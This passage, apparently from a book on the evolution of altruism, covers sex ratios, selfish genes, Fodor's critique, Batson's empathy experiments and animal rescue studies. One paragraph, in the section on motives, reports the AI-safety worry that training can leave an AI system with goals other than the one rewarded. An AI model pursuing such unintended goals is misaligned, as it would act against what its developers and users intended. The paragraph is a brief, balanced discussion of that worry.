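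### Why there are so many males

In species whose males contribute only sperm, a population would usually grow faster if it had fewer males. Farmers take advantage of this by keeping one bull for many cows. Yet most animal species with separate sexes produce about as many males as females, even those such as elephant seals, in which a few males father most of the young.

The statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher gave the standard explanation in *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection* (1930). Every offspring has one father and one mother, so males and females have the same total number of offspring. If males are rarer, the average male must have more offspring than the average female.

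The table compares two populations, each with 100 adults, five offspring per female, and enough males to fertilise all the females.

| | 20 males, 80 females | 50 males, 50 females |
|---|---|---|
| Total offspring | 400 | 250 |
| Offspring per male | 20 | 5 |
| Offspring per female | 5 | 5 |
| Grandchildren of a mother with one son and four daughters | 40 | 25 |
| Grandchildren of a mother with five sons | 100 | 25 |

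If each female has five offspring, a planner who wanted a population of 100 to grow would choose 20 males and 80 females over 50 of each. But with only 20 males, a mother with five sons has 100 grandchildren, while a typical mother has 40. Variants that make mothers produce more sons therefore spread, and males become more common. The advantage of producing sons shrinks as they do, and disappears when the sexes are equal in number. Every mother then has 25 grandchildren, fewer than the typical mother had at the start. If males became more common than females, selection would favour daughters in the same way.

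In 1990, David Conover and David Van Voorhees reported such a change in the Atlantic silverside, a fish whose sex depends partly on water temperature. They kept populations at constant temperatures that initially produced too many of one sex. Over several generations, the rarer sex increased until the numbers were about equal.

Strictly, Fisher's argument predicts equal spending on sons and daughters, so if a son takes twice as much food to raise, there should be half as many sons. It also assumes that males compete for mates across the whole population. In some tiny wasps, a few mothers lay eggs in the same place and their offspring mate there before the daughters fly off. A mother's sons then compete largely with one another, and extra sons add little to her number of grandchildren. Hamilton calculated in 1967 that with *n* unrelated mothers, selection favours a proportion of sons equal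 to

(*n* − 1)/2*n*

This gives 25 per cent sons for two mothers and 45 per cent for ten. For a single mother it gives zero, which in practice means just enough sons to fertilise her daughters. In that case selection does produce roughly the ratio that someone planning for growth would choose, because a mother who produces mostly daughters also has more grandchildren. Goodnight counts explanations of biased sex ratios among the "stunning successes" of the approach that failed with Wynne-Edwards.

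### Gene variants that cheat

Selection sometimes favours a gene variant that harms individuals. A male mouse with one copy of an ordinary variant passes it to half of his offspring on average. Sinervo (1997), in *Levels of Selection*, puts the share of sperm carrying a variant called *t* at 85 to 95 per cent in males with one copy. Males with two copies of *t* are sterile.

Suppose mice leave two offspring each on average, and a male with one copy of *t* passes it to 90 per cent of his offspring. A male carrier then leaves 1.8 offspring with *t*, and a female carrier, who passes it to half of hers, leaves 1. Half of the carriers are male, so the average is 1.4, and while *t* is rare the number of carriers grows by 40 per cent each generation. *t* would still spread if carriers had a quarter fewer offspring than other mice, because each would leave an average of 0.75 × 1.4 = 1.05 offspring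 with *t*.

As *t* becomes more common, more males inherit two copies and leave no offspring, which eventually stops its spread. The geneticist Richard Lewontin proposed in 1962 that *t* was also held back by the extinction of small groups in which every male was sterile. His conclusion rested on computer simulations, so Marín and colleagues left the study out of their count.

Biologists call such variants cheats or selfish genes, but *t* has no aim of its own. It is a cluster of linked genes that anyone designing a fertile mouse would leave out, because some of the genes impair all of the male's sperm while another protects the sperm that carry the cluster.

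A similar variant could wipe out a whole population. Hamilton pointed out in 1967 that if a Y chromosome got into nearly all of a male's successful sperm, it would spread, and fewer and fewer females would be born. Selection would keep favouring the chromosome even if the population was dying out for lack of females.

### Fodor's objection

The philosopher Jerry Fodor agreed that selection has no mind, and argued that biologists had overlooked what follows from this. He made this argument in articles from 2007 onwards and in *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010), written with the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini.

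Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise. If every ancestor whose heart pumped also had a heart that thumped, the two traits occurred in the same animals and were associated with the same numbers of offspring. Biologists nevertheless hold that selection favoured hearts for pumping and that the noise is a side effect. Fodor asked what could make this true.

A person building a heart can intend it to pump and be indifferent to the noise it makes, even if neither is possible without the other. Natural selection has no intentions, so it cannot distinguish between the two traits in this way.

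Fodor also considered whether a law of nature might connect pumping, but not thumping, with reproductive success. He argued that no such laws exist, because the value of a trait depends too much on the rest of the organism and its surroundings. Large size, for example, helps some animals and harms others. Fodor concluded that without a mind or a law to separate the traits, there is no fact about which one selection favoured, and that natural selection therefore cannot explain why organisms have the traits they do. He did not deny that species evolve or share ancestors.

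If Fodor is right, much of the biology of helping is in doubt. For example, the distinction between signals and cues would have no basis if selection could not favour a scent for one of its effects rather than another.

Two traits can always occur together even though only one of them causes survival. Elliott Sober illustrated this in *The Nature of Selection* (1984) with a toy in which balls of several sizes fall through layers with progressively smaller holes. Only the smallest balls are green, and all of them are. When a child shakes the toy, the green balls collect at the bottom because they are small, and their colour makes no difference. Sober described this as selection *of* green balls but selection *for* small size, although the toy has no intentions about either.

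Fodor could answer that the toy has a simple mechanism governed by known laws, whereas no single mechanism makes traits succeed in all organisms. But biologists can find a cause in one organism without a law that covers all of them. Ordinary physics and chemistry explain how the heart's pumping moves blood, which carries oxygen to tissues that die without it. The explanation would be different for a plant or an ant, but this one is still true of the heart.

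Another reply is that the two traits would have had different effects if they had occurred separately. An animal whose heart pumped silently would have lived, while one whose heart made noise without pumping would have died. Fodor objected that selection acts only on animals that exist, so it cannot respond to merely possible ones. This is true, but it does not defeat the reply. A match lights because of the friction and not the scratching sound, even though the match cannot respond to a merely possible strike without the sound. In the same way, the hypothetical silent heart helps us identify the cause, but selection does not have to respond to it.

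Experiments can often separate traits that occur together in nature. For example, an artificial heart can keep a person alive by moving blood in a continuous flow, without beating. Fodor asked whether selection favoured polar bears for being white or for matching their surroundings. In 2010, Sacha Vignieri and colleagues tested a similar case by placing light and dark plasticine mice on both light and dark ground. On both, predators more often attacked the models that stood out, so the advantage came from matching the background rather than from being light or dark. Such experiments show which causes operate now, but biologists need other evidence that the same causes operated in the past.

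Being white and reflecting all colours of visible light about equally are two descriptions of one trait, so no experiment could separate them. A person can want a white coat without ever having thought about wavelengths, so Fodor is right that intentions can make finer distinctions than selection can. But this does not threaten evolutionary explanation, because if two descriptions refer to the same cause, the same animals survive whichever description a biologist uses.

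Fodor's contrast between natural selection and human breeders is also less sharp than it looks. A farmer who breeds from the best-laying hens may want only more eggs but end up with hens that attack one another. The farmer's intention explains the choice of hens, but the traits that spread are the heritable ones that made those hens lay more than their cagemates. Overall, the replies to Fodor succeed, because selection can favour one trait over another that always accompanies it, as long as the two differ in their effects.

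### Is evolution an optimisation process?

Optimising means making some quantity as large or as small as conditions allow. Engineers use simulated evolution to do this. In the experiments with food-sharing robots, the quantity optimised was a robot's points. It is less clear whether wild populations optimise anything.

In simple cases, organisms seem to evolve to maximise their number of offspring. If one variant always leaves 3 offspring and another always leaves 2, the average rises towards 3 as the first variant replaces the second. Biologists also successfully predict behaviour by asking which available option would bring an animal the most offspring, as in the work on brood size. The biologist Alan Grafen has tried to justify this practice by proving mathematical links between natural selection and organisms that act as if they were maximising their inclusive fitness.

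Critics answer that selection has no fixed quantity to maximise. In the sex-ratio example, selection reduced the typical mother's grandchildren from 40 to 25. In the model of paired altruists and selfish organisms, average fitness fell from 9 towards 5. The statistician P. A. P. Moran showed in 1964 that when the effects of two genes depend on each other, average fitness can fall even if each combination of genes has a constant fitness. Mutation and chance can also carry a population away from the best available variant.

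Optimisation does not require an aim, though some people reject the word because it suggests that evolution is trying to achieve something. Water running downhill reduces its potential energy and settles in the first hollow it reaches, even if there is lower ground beyond the next ridge. Similarly, selection can leave a population with the best of the nearby variants when reaching a much better one would require several harmful steps.

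The word "optimises" is useful if the writer specifies what increases and under what conditions. "Evolution optimises for reproduction" is too vague because it leaves out whose reproduction. For example, the gene variant *t* increased its own transmission while harming male mice. Fisher's equal sex ratio follows from individual mothers' reproduction, even though it limits population growth. Muir's hens improved because he selected whole cages. The phrase is also a poor guide to what an animal wants, since selection for a behaviour need not produce a desire for its effect on reproduction ("Why a motive is not the selection that produced it").

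## Why a motive is not the selection that produced it

People eat cake because they like sweet things, and hardly anyone eats it to have more descendants. The liking still has an evolutionary explanation. Before farming, food was often short and sugar came mostly from ripe fruit and honey, so people who sought out sweet things tended to leave more descendants. The ancestors of cats ate almost nothing but meat and gained no such advantage. Cats cannot taste sugar, because one of the genes for the sweet taste receptor no longer works.

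Sugar is now cheap, and eating too much of it damages people's health, but people still enjoy cake just as much. The liking for sweetness does not even depend on getting energy. Fred Sheffield and Thornton Roby found in 1950 that hungry rats kept choosing a solution of saccharin, which is sweet but supplies no energy. Selection could favour a liking for sweetness because sweet foods usually supplied energy in the past, and the liking remains when the energy is missing.

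### Executing adaptations

In *The Past Explains the Present* (1990), the anthropologist Tooby and the psychologist Cosmides argued that all adaptive behaviour comes from adaptations that selection built in past environments. These adaptations produce adaptive behaviour now only if the present resembles the past in the ways they depend on. Tooby and Cosmides later summarised this by saying that organisms execute adaptations rather than maximise fitness.

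Tooby and Cosmides criticised researchers who explained behaviour by showing how it increases reproduction today. Robin Dunbar had suggested that the variety of animal societies comes from one underlying rule, such as rearing as many offspring as possible, applied in different circumstances. Austin Hughes had called it methodologically weak to explain present behaviour by past advantages. Tooby and Cosmides replied that the present effects of a behaviour come too late to have caused the design of the animal that performs it. They are right about the causes, but Hughes had a point about the evidence, because researchers can count the offspring that people have now but must largely infer how their distant ancestors lived.

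Tooby and Cosmides also suggested why people confuse a motive with the selection that produced it. Some minds contain systems that represent a goal and adjust behaviour until the animal reaches it. Natural selection also involves feedback, since variants that reproduce well become more common, and this looks like the pursuit of a goal. People can then easily mistake evolution's supposed goal for the organism's own.

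A chess program wins games by executing instructions, but organisms do not maximise fitness by executing adaptations in the same way. The program computes a score for the positions it considers and picks moves that raise the score, so something inside it represents how well the game is going. Nothing in a taste for sugar represents a number of descendants, and the taste does not fade when sugar stops helping people to have them.

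In *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), the AI researcher Yudkowsky asks why selection did not give people one overriding desire for inclusive fitness. He thinks such a creature is possible in principle. It would not need a separate desire for food, because it would eat once it had worked out that starving animals leave no young. But animals had been learning from rewards for many millions of years before any could reason that far ahead. An animal that likes the taste of fat will look for more of it, even though it cannot foresee that fat eaten in autumn will keep it alive to breed in spring.

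When human ancestors became able to plan, they planned how to get the things they already liked. This required much smaller changes than rebuilding their motives around inclusive fitness, a concept nobody had until the twentieth century. Selection has no foresight, so it could not adapt these desires in advance to contraceptives or sweets. People therefore have many separate desires, for food, sex, status, music and the welfare of their children, which each tended to be associated with reproduction in the past.

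Some writers on AI safety use the gap between motive and selection as an analogy. They warn that training may reward an AI system for one thing but leave it with other goals, which could have quite different results once circumstances change. Critics answer that selection never had one constant target, whereas developers can train a system towards a single goal from the start. They add that most people still want much of what their ancestors wanted, including children. Defenders reply that the warning applies even if desires stay the same, provided those desires now have different consequences.

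### The warbler and the cuckoo

An animal can help another even when helping brings it no evolutionary benefit. When a cuckoo lays its egg in a reed warbler's nest, the cuckoo chick pushes out the warblers' own eggs or young. The warblers then feed the chick until it is several times heavier than they are. They lose their whole brood and gain nothing genetically from the bird they raise.

In 1998, Nicholas Davies, Rebecca Kilner and David Noble published experiments on what prompts warblers to feed cuckoo chicks. They put a single young blackbird or song thrush, about the size of a cuckoo chick, into warblers' nests. The warblers fed it, though less than they would have fed a cuckoo. When a loudspeaker beside the nest played the begging calls of a cuckoo chick, which sound like a whole brood of hungry warblers, the parents brought the blackbird or thrush as much food as they bring to a real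 cuckoo.

A small calculation shows how selection could keep such a rule despite the cuckoos. Suppose that warblers which feed any chick in the nest raise 3 young, or none if there is a cuckoo. Fussier warblers abandon chicks that look wrong. This lets them start again after a cuckoo and raise 1 young on average, but they also abandon one in ten of their own broods by mistake. If a proportion *x* of nests contain cuckoos, the averages are

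feeds every chick: 3(1 − *x*)

abandons odd-looking chicks: 2.7(1 − *x*) + *x*

Fussiness is better only if more than about 23 per cent of nests contain a cuckoo. When one nest in ten has a cuckoo, the undiscriminating warblers average 2.7 young and the fussy ones 2.53. So feeding every chick is the better rule on average, although it is disastrous for the warblers that get a cuckoo.

Whether a warbler has any motive when it feeds a chick is a separate question ("How researchers test whether an animal means to help"). The example would also not persuade someone who thinks warblers want to rear their own offspring, because a bird that mistook the cuckoo for its own chick would behave the same way. Human adoption is harder to explain as a mistake, because people who adopt an unrelated child know that it did not inherit their genes, and many love it as much as they would have loved a child of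 their own. Their love is for the child, even though selection favoured parental love because it usually benefited the parents' biological offspring.

Kindness to strangers may have a similar history. If people once lived in small groups, most of those they saw in need would have been relatives or neighbours who could return the favour, so selection would usually have favoured a readiness to help whoever was in trouble. That readiness could then persist in cities full of people who will never meet again. Ernst Fehr and Joseph Henrich disputed this account in 2003, arguing that our ancestors often did meet strangers and that people today readily distinguish a single encounter from a lasting relationship. Kindness to strangers may have evolved for other reasons, but whatever they were, they need not be a person's motives for being kind.

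### From selfish genes to selfish people

Many people have drawn the opposite conclusion, by an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. Natural selection spreads gene variants that get more copies of themselves into later generations.
2. Natural selection produced the human capacity for kindness.
3. Therefore kind people are really seeking an advantage for themselves, whether or not they know it.

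Even if variants that led to helping became common because they benefited the helper's genes, it doesn't follow that helpers want that benefit. That conclusion requires a further assumption, that people want whatever effect made their desires spread. The taste for sugar is a counterexample, because it spread by leading people to energy-rich food, yet people can want something sweet without wanting energy. The assumption would also imply that someone who snatches a hand from a hot stove is trying to have more descendants.

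As with the "selfish" ant pupa, what spreads genes need not benefit the individual. A woman who dies saving her three children from a fire may leave more copies of her genes than if she had saved only herself, but she does not benefit from dying.

The zoologist Michael Ghiselin is the usual example of a cynic about altruism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* quotes his 1974 line, "Scratch an 'altruist' and watch a 'hypocrite' bleed". A better argument for this suspicion is that others can exploit a person who gives without calculation, and they reward a person who seems generous. Selection might therefore favour people who look kind but help only when it benefits them. Robert Trivers suggested in 1976 that it might even favour self-deception, because people who are unaware of their own selfish motives are less likely to reveal them. If he was right,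 people's sincere reports that they act from kindness are poor evidence that they do.

Selection for seeming trustworthy could have produced people who pretended to care about others or people who really did. The economist Robert Frank argued in 1988 that people are fairly good at telling real concern from pretence, so the surest way to gain the rewards of seeming trustworthy may be to actually care about others. Which outcome selection favoured depends on how easily our ancestors could detect pretence, which nobody can measure.

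Psychological egoism, a much older view, does not depend on evolution. May (2011), in *Psychological Egoism*, defines it as the thesis that "deep down" we are always motivated by what we perceive to be our own self-interest. His example is Pam, who saves Jim from a burning office building. An egoist can grant that Pam wanted Jim to live, but will say she wanted it as a means to something else, perhaps to feel like a hero or to escape guilt. In *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009), written for the National Humanities Center, Daniel Batson quotes La Rochefoucauld's version: "The most disinterested love is, after all, but a kind of bargain".

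The dispute is therefore about desires that people have for their own sake. Someone might want to go to a café only because they want an espresso. Such a chain of reasons has to end somewhere, and philosophers call the desire at the end "ultimate", though it is still a proximate cause in Mayr's sense. Egoists hold that every ultimate desire is for some benefit to oneself. Hedonists are egoists who hold that the only benefits we ultimately want are pleasure and the avoidance of pain.

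Egoism is hard to refute because an egoist can always say that the benefit is a feeling. But if Pam felt relief when Jim was safe, she probably felt it because she already cared whether he lived, in which case the relief came from the concern and cannot have been its purpose. An egoist can answer that her upbringing had taught her to feel bad when others suffer. Egoism also has to explain every human motive, including some that have little to do with kindness. In the eighteenth century Joseph Butler pointed to revenge, since a vengeful person may want an enemy to suffer without expecting to gain anything. If some people want this for its own sake, egoism is false, though that would not prove that anyone is a psychological altruist.

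### Could selection favour real concern?

Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson tried to use evolution to refute egoism in *Unto Others* (1998). They asked which motives would most reliably make a parent look after its young, and argued that a parent that cares only about its own feelings has more ways to fail.

Suppose a parent notices that its baby is hungry. If the parent wants the baby to be well for the baby's sake, noticing the hunger only has to arouse that desire. If the parent wants only its own comfort, noticing the hunger has to cause distress, and the parent also has to believe that feeding the baby will relieve the distress. If each of these links works 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the caring parent feeds the baby on 95 per cent of occasions and the comfort-seeking parent on about 90 per cent. A parent with both motives fails to feed the baby only when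 both motives fail at once, about one occasion in 200.

Sober and Wilson added that a desire for the baby's welfare should have been no harder to evolve than other desires, since the parent already needs to form beliefs about the baby and to want things. It should not use much more energy either. They concluded that selection probably produced parents with both kinds of motive, and that human beings are therefore not purely hedonists.

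The philosopher Stephen Stich replied in *Evolution, Altruism and Cognitive Architecture* (2007) that the comfort-seeking parent's belief could be more reliable than Sober and Wilson assume. They treat it as an ordinary belief, which new evidence or bad reasoning could upset. But minds also seem to contain information that other beliefs hardly affect, such as the knowledge of grammar that lets people recognise a badly formed sentence even if they can't state the rule. Selection could have built in the belief that feeding the baby brings relief and made it just as hard to change. If that belief never failed, the comfort-seeking parent would also feed the baby on 95 per cent of occasions.

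Stich's reply is a good one. A parent would still benefit from a second motive in case the first failed, but the second could be equally selfish, such as pleasure at the sight of a contented baby. Sober and Wilson describe a plausible way concern for others could have evolved, which is enough to answer anyone who thinks evolution rules it out. To show that it did evolve, they would need evidence about how human motivation works.

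In *The Ways of Altruism* (2018), Gualtiero Piccinini and Armin Schulz proposed classifying a desire by its origin as well as its aim. A girl whose parents praise her for sharing may come to want her friends to be happy for their own sake. But her desire came from learning by reward, which even sea slugs can do and which presumably evolved because it benefited the learner. Piccinini and Schulz call this "non-classical" altruism. "Classical" altruism requires a desire for another's good that came from a biologically altruistic mechanism or arose by accident. An innate desire to help unrelated members of one's group might qualify.

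By this standard, even a mother's devotion to her child would seem to be non-classical, because it evolved by increasing the number of her own offspring. The classification could help predict behaviour; for example, a desire learned from praise might weaken if the praise stopped. But the girl and the mother each want another person's good for that person's sake, so both are psychological altruists as defined here, whatever the origin of the desire. Piccinini and Schulz also use "altruism" more broadly, counting some desires for another's good that are only a means to one's own. The man who lends his ladder in order to borrow a drill could then be a non-classical altruist.

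### Batson's experiments

Batson, a social psychologist, has spent about four decades testing whether people ever want another person's good for its own sake. He focused on empathy, meaning feelings such as sympathy, compassion and tenderness towards someone in need. In many studies, people who felt more empathy helped more. Egoism could also explain this, because empathy could be unpleasant and people could help to make it stop.

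Batson and his colleagues reasoned that if people help only to end an unpleasant feeling, they should leave instead when leaving is easier. In an experiment published in 1981, 44 students each watched a recording of Elaine, who was working with the experimenters, doing a task while she appeared to receive electric shocks. The students believed they were watching another student live. After her second trial, Elaine said that a childhood trauma had made her unusually sensitive to shocks. The experimenter then asked the student watching to take her place.

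The team varied empathy by showing each student a questionnaire on values and interests, supposedly completed by Elaine, with answers either very similar to the student's own or very different. They told some students that they would have to watch eight more trials if they refused to take the shocks, and told others that they were free to go. The table gives the proportion in each group who agreed to take the shocks.

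| | Free to leave | Had to keep watching |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine very different (low empathy) | 18% | 64% |
| Elaine very similar (high empathy) | 91% | 82% |

Students who felt little empathy mostly left if they could, as the egoistic explanation predicts. Those who felt more empathy took Elaine's place whether or not they could leave. Each group had only 11 students, so the 18 and 91 per cent are 2 and 10 people. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the same pattern in further experiments with a different person in need and a different way of making escape easy.

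In one exception, the team told students that the shocks would be "clearly painful but not harmful", and even those who felt a good deal of empathy helped less if they could leave. Their concern could still have been real, because a person can want to help and want even more to avoid pain.

A better egoist reply to the main result is that leaving the room does not stop people from thinking about what they saw. If students who felt strongly for Elaine expected her to stay on their minds, helping was the only way to get relief. Stocks and colleagues tested this in 2009 by varying how easily participants thought they could put the person's suffering out of their minds. Even when participants believed this would be easy, those who felt more empathy still helped more than those who felt less.

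Fear of disapproval is another possible motive. In 1986 Fultz, Batson and colleagues gave students notes from Janet, a lonely first-year who was hoping to make a friend, and invited them to spend time with her. Some believed that Janet and the experimenter would know if they refused. For others, the team used anonymous forms and sealed envelopes and promised that Janet would never learn of the invitation. Students told to imagine Janet's feelings offered more time than those told to read her notes objectively, even when a refusal would have been secret.

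These instructions may not work as the experimenters intended. McAuliffe, Carter, Berhane and colleagues (2020), in *Is Empathy the Default Response to Suffering?*, combined the results of many such experiments. They found that telling people to be objective reduced empathy, but telling them to imagine the other person's feelings did not significantly increase it compared with giving no instructions. *Brief empathy interventions online can decrease but not increase empathic tendencies* (Tagesson, Wallin and Pärnamets, 2025) reports a similar result. Janet's readers may therefore have differed mainly because half were holding back their sympathy. That still fits a link between empathy and helping, though being told to stay detached might also make people less helpful for other reasons. The experiment with Elaine does not have this problem, because it varied similarity instead of instructions.

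Cialdini and colleagues argued in 1997 that people help those with whom they feel "oneness", and that empathy plays no part in causing the help. If I see you as part of myself, perhaps I am helping myself. They measured oneness by asking people to pick which of several pairs of circles, overlapping to different degrees, best represented a relationship, and to rate how far they would use the word "we" to describe it. These answers show closeness, but someone who says "we" of a friend does not believe that the friend's toothache will hurt them too. Egoism would require something more like a 30-year-old saving for her own old age, where giver and receiver are the same person. Batson and colleagues also repeated the work with changes to the method and found that empathy did contribute to helping.

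Batson's case for altruism works by elimination, so its strength depends on how complete his list of alternatives is. In the Stanford entry, Doris, Stich and colleagues (2025) point out that many people believe in an all-knowing God who punishes the unkind, and sealed envelopes would hide nothing from such a God. People might also help because they want to follow a moral principle or a custom for its own sake, which would be neither egoistic nor altruistic. Some helping may happen without a desire for any result, as a habit that past rewards built up or as an innate response that worked for our ancestors, rather like the warbler's response to begging calls.

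The link between empathy and helping looks secure. A preregistered 2018 study with 680 online participants strongly supported it. Batson has also made two popular egoistic explanations, relief and fear of disapproval, much less convincing. His conclusion that people sometimes want another's good for its own sake is a reasonable reading of the results, and I know of no egoistic account that explains them as simply. But it remains open to the objections about God, principles and habit.

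### Whom kindness favours

It is still true that parents love their children because of natural selection, in the sense that selection produced that love. Selection can explain why people have such motives at all, and why they feel them more strongly for some people than for others. Tooby and Cosmides (2015) argue that a good model of an evolved psychological mechanism should predict patterns in behaviour, and their examples include helping relatives.

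In a 2007 study, Debra Lieberman and her colleagues looked for the cues that people use to recognise siblings. An older child can see its mother caring for a new baby, which is strong evidence that the baby is a brother or sister. A younger child could not have seen its mother care for an older sibling as a baby, and has to rely on weaker evidence, such as how many years they have lived together. The researchers asked people how many favours they did for a sibling and whether they would donate a kidney to them. Younger siblings were more willing to help the longer they had lived with the older one. Among older siblings who had seen their mother care for the baby, the number of years made little difference.

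People's stated reasons alone would not lead us to expect this pattern, since few people would say that they are fond of a brother because of how long they shared a house with him. But the finding is about what determines the strength of the concern, and it leaves open whether the concern is for the brother's own sake. A woman who offers her brother a kidney may want only his recovery, and selection may still be part of the reason she would not offer it to a colleague.

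The same distinction applies to the students who took Elaine's place. They were much more willing to help her when she seemed to be like them. Perhaps similarity was once a cue to kinship or shared group membership, and selection favoured sympathy that responded to it. Or perhaps people just find it easier to imagine the feelings of someone like themselves. Either explanation would account for why sympathy is partial without making it disguised self-interest.

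## How researchers test whether an animal means to help

A rat that frees another rat cannot describe its feelings, as Batson's students could when he asked about Elaine, so researchers infer its motive from when it helps and when it does not. Four explanations come up repeatedly, and each could account for the same rescue, but they differ in what should make the animal start or stop helping.

| Why the animal might help | When it should help | When it should not |
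|---|---|---|
| A fixed response to a trigger | Whenever the trigger is present, even if nobody benefits | When the trigger is missing, however great the need |
| A wish for company | When release brings the other within reach, distressed or not | When release sends the other somewhere else |
| Relief of its own distress | When the other's distress is upsetting and hard to avoid | When it can easily get away, or is too calm to mind |
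| Concern for the other | When help leaves the other better off | When help would leave the other worse off |

An animal may help because it wants company, relief from its own distress, or the other animal's good. In each case it acts intentionally, because it represents an outcome and works towards it, but only concern for the other animal is psychological altruism. An experiment can therefore show that an animal meant to open a door without showing that it was concerned for the animal behind it.

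### Ants that dig and rats that open doors

The desert ant *Cataglyphis cursor* lives in sand, which sometimes collapses on it. Nowbahari, Scohier and colleagues (2009), in *Ants, Cataglyphis cursor, Use Precisely Directed Rescue Behavior to Free Entrapped Relatives*, tied an ant by its waist to a disc of filter paper with nylon thread and buried the disc so that only the ant's front half stuck out. They then gave five ants from one colony seven minutes with the captive. In nine tests the captive was an active nestmate, and the ants tried to rescue it every time. The ants never attempted a rescue in the other 45 tests, in which the snare was empty or held an ant from another colony, an ant of another species, a young cricket or a nestmate that the team had chilled until it stopped moving. They attacked the strangers and the crickets, and ignored the chilled nestmates and the empty snares.

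An active captive evidently gives off a signal that a chilled one does not, probably a chemical one with a component specific to the colony. That signal alone could trigger digging and leg-pulling. But the rescuers also bit the nylon thread holding the captive once they had exposed it, and Nowbahari and colleagues found it hard to see how a simple call for help could direct them to do that. *Do They Know What They Are Doing?* (2024), a study of red wood ants, likewise concludes from the many snare experiments that rescuers can identify exactly what is holding the captive.

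A fairly simple rule might be enough to produce this behaviour, such as biting anything that touches a calling nestmate and does not smell of the colony. Nobody has shown that ants use this particular rule, but other findings suggest that rescue depends heavily on signals and on the ants' readiness to respond to them. In experiments that Miler and Turza (2021) review in *O Sister, Where Art Thou?*, the youngest workers of the same species prompted almost no rescue when trapped and never bit the snare when other ants were trapped, while foragers rescued most. The researchers attribute this to glands and senses that mature with age. Such differences in readiness to respond, like the differences in gene activity found between rescuers and bystanders in 2026, need not reflect differences in concern.

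In the best-known experiment on rats, Ben-Ami Bartal, Decety and Mason (*Helping a cagemate in need*, 2011) shut one rat in a plastic tube and left its cagemate free in the arena around it. The tube's door opened only from outside, and the free rat had to push hard enough to tip the door over. Nobody trained the rats to do this. They had one session a day for 12 days, and if the free rat had not opened the door by a set time, the experimenter opened it halfway.

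By the last few days, 23 of 30 free rats were regularly opening the door within minutes, having taken about a week on average to learn. Only 5 of 40 rats became regular openers in the three control groups, where the tube was empty, held a toy rat, or was empty while the cagemate sat loose behind a perforated screen. Rats that had just learned to open the door froze when it fell with a bang, but later they stopped freezing and settled on pushing the door up with their heads. This is good evidence that they expected the door to fall and meant to open it.

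The paper goes further and attributes the rescues to empathy. It also defines pro-social behaviour as action "intended to benefit another", so calling the rats pro-social already credits them with a motive. The same group's 2014 paper defines pro-social behaviour by its effect on others' well-being, which leaves the motive open.

In 2012 Marco Vasconcelos, Karen Hollis, Elise Nowbahari and Alex Kacelnik compared the two experiments. Hollis and Nowbahari had worked on the ants. According to *Rat and ant rescues 'don't show empathy'* (2012), a summary from Oxford University, they pointed out that the rats and ants behaved similarly, pulling at the captive's legs or tail and then biting at the restraint, yet researchers had explained only the rats' behaviour by empathy. They argued that to prove empathy, an experiment must show that the helper understands the other's feelings and is trying to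 improve them. Such a helper would, for example, move away from a captive if that calmed it.

Psychologists can already test whether an animal acts for the sake of an outcome. They teach a rat to press a lever for food, then make that food unappealing by pairing it with illness, away from the lever. If the rat then presses less, even before the lever has delivered that food again, it must have been pressing because it wanted the food. If it presses as much as before, the pressing is a habit. Vasconcelos and colleagues noted that nobody had run the equivalent test on rescue, which would change whether release is good for the captive and check whether the helper adjusts its behaviour accordingly.

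Their comparison suggests that rescue alone is poor evidence of empathy. Rats and ants may still rescue for different reasons, because quite different mechanisms can produce similar behaviour, and there is other evidence about rats.

### Company, curiosity and habit

If rats open the door for company, they should stop opening it when the captive cannot join them. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues turned the tube around so that the captive came out into a separate arena. Nine rats kept opening the door for a captive over about four weeks, and eventually stopped opening it when the tube was empty. But all nine had first spent 12 days in the ordinary test, where opening the door brought company, and the team had dropped three rats that failed to learn.

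*Critical issues in experimental studies of prosociality in non-human species* says that every control rat had first done the ordinary test, and calls this a major confound. That is an overstatement, because the 40 rats with empty tubes, toys and screens had not, but the criticism is fair for the no-contact test. Alan Silberberg and colleagues repeated that test in 2014 with inexperienced rats, which took longer to open the door when the captive went elsewhere than when it came out to join them. Some rats also kept working at a door that never opened, so they may not have been trying to release anyone.

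*Animal empathy reconsidered* (Newen, Griem and colleagues, 2026) cites two later experiments with conflicting results. Heslin and Brown found that rats stopped helping when no contact could follow, while Cox and Reichel found that they helped anyway. Researchers can also vary the other animal's distress while keeping the company the same. *Why help others?* (2023) describes voles that opened a door for a companion soaked in water but did so less for a dry one, although a dry vole presumably offers just as much company.

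The chocolate experiment measured how much rats valued freeing a cagemate. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues gave each free rat two tubes, one holding its cagemate and the other holding five chocolate chips. After the first few days, the rat opened both equally quickly. Rats given chocolate and an empty tube ate 4.8 chips on average, while those that also freed a cagemate ate 3.5 and the cagemate ate the rest. The free rats may have been sharing, as many reports said, but the cagemates could also have helped themselves, or the free rats may have eaten more slowly because they were busy with their companions. The equal speed shows that the rats valued freeing a cagemate, but they may have done it for the company.

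In *Rescue-like Behaviour in Mice is Mediated by Their Interest in the Restraint*, Ueno, Suemitsu and colleagues (2019) raised the possibility that mice free trapped cagemates because the tube itself attracts them. The team closed a tube with a paper lid that mice could gnaw through. Ten mice released cagemates from a transparent tube but did not open the lid when the tube held a ball of yarn, although they spent time near it. When the team covered the tube with white tape to hide the yarn, the mice opened it about as quickly as they had for a cagemate. With two captives to free, the mice took a long time to reach the second, and spent much of that time sitting in the tube that the first had left.

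We would not expect a mouse rushing to relieve suffering to stop and sit in the tube. The result with the opaque tube is weaker evidence, because the same ten mice took part in all three conditions. A mouse that has found a companion in a tube before may open one it cannot see into in case there is another inside. Ueno and colleagues also gave mice oxytocin, a hormone that can increase their response to others' fear, but the mice did not open the tube sooner. This is evidence against empathy only if the dose would have increased empathy in this situation.

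Rats seem to open the tube less from curiosity about it than from habit. In *Are There Multiple Motivators for Helping Behavior in Rats?*, Silva, Silva and colleagues (2020) added a second door that swung only outwards, so that no rat could enter the tube after the captive left. Rats still learned to open it. The rats that opened it soonest did not spend more time with the captive afterwards, though one might expect them to if they were seeking company.

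The team then gave the best openers an empty box for 12 days. The rats kept opening it, and in one of the two experiments they opened it faster than when they had first had a captive to free. Rats that began with an empty box or a toy rarely opened it. Silva and colleagues conclude that a trapped companion starts the behaviour and that learning can then keep it going. This does not quite contradict the 2011 result, since those rats had four weeks to stop opening an empty tube.

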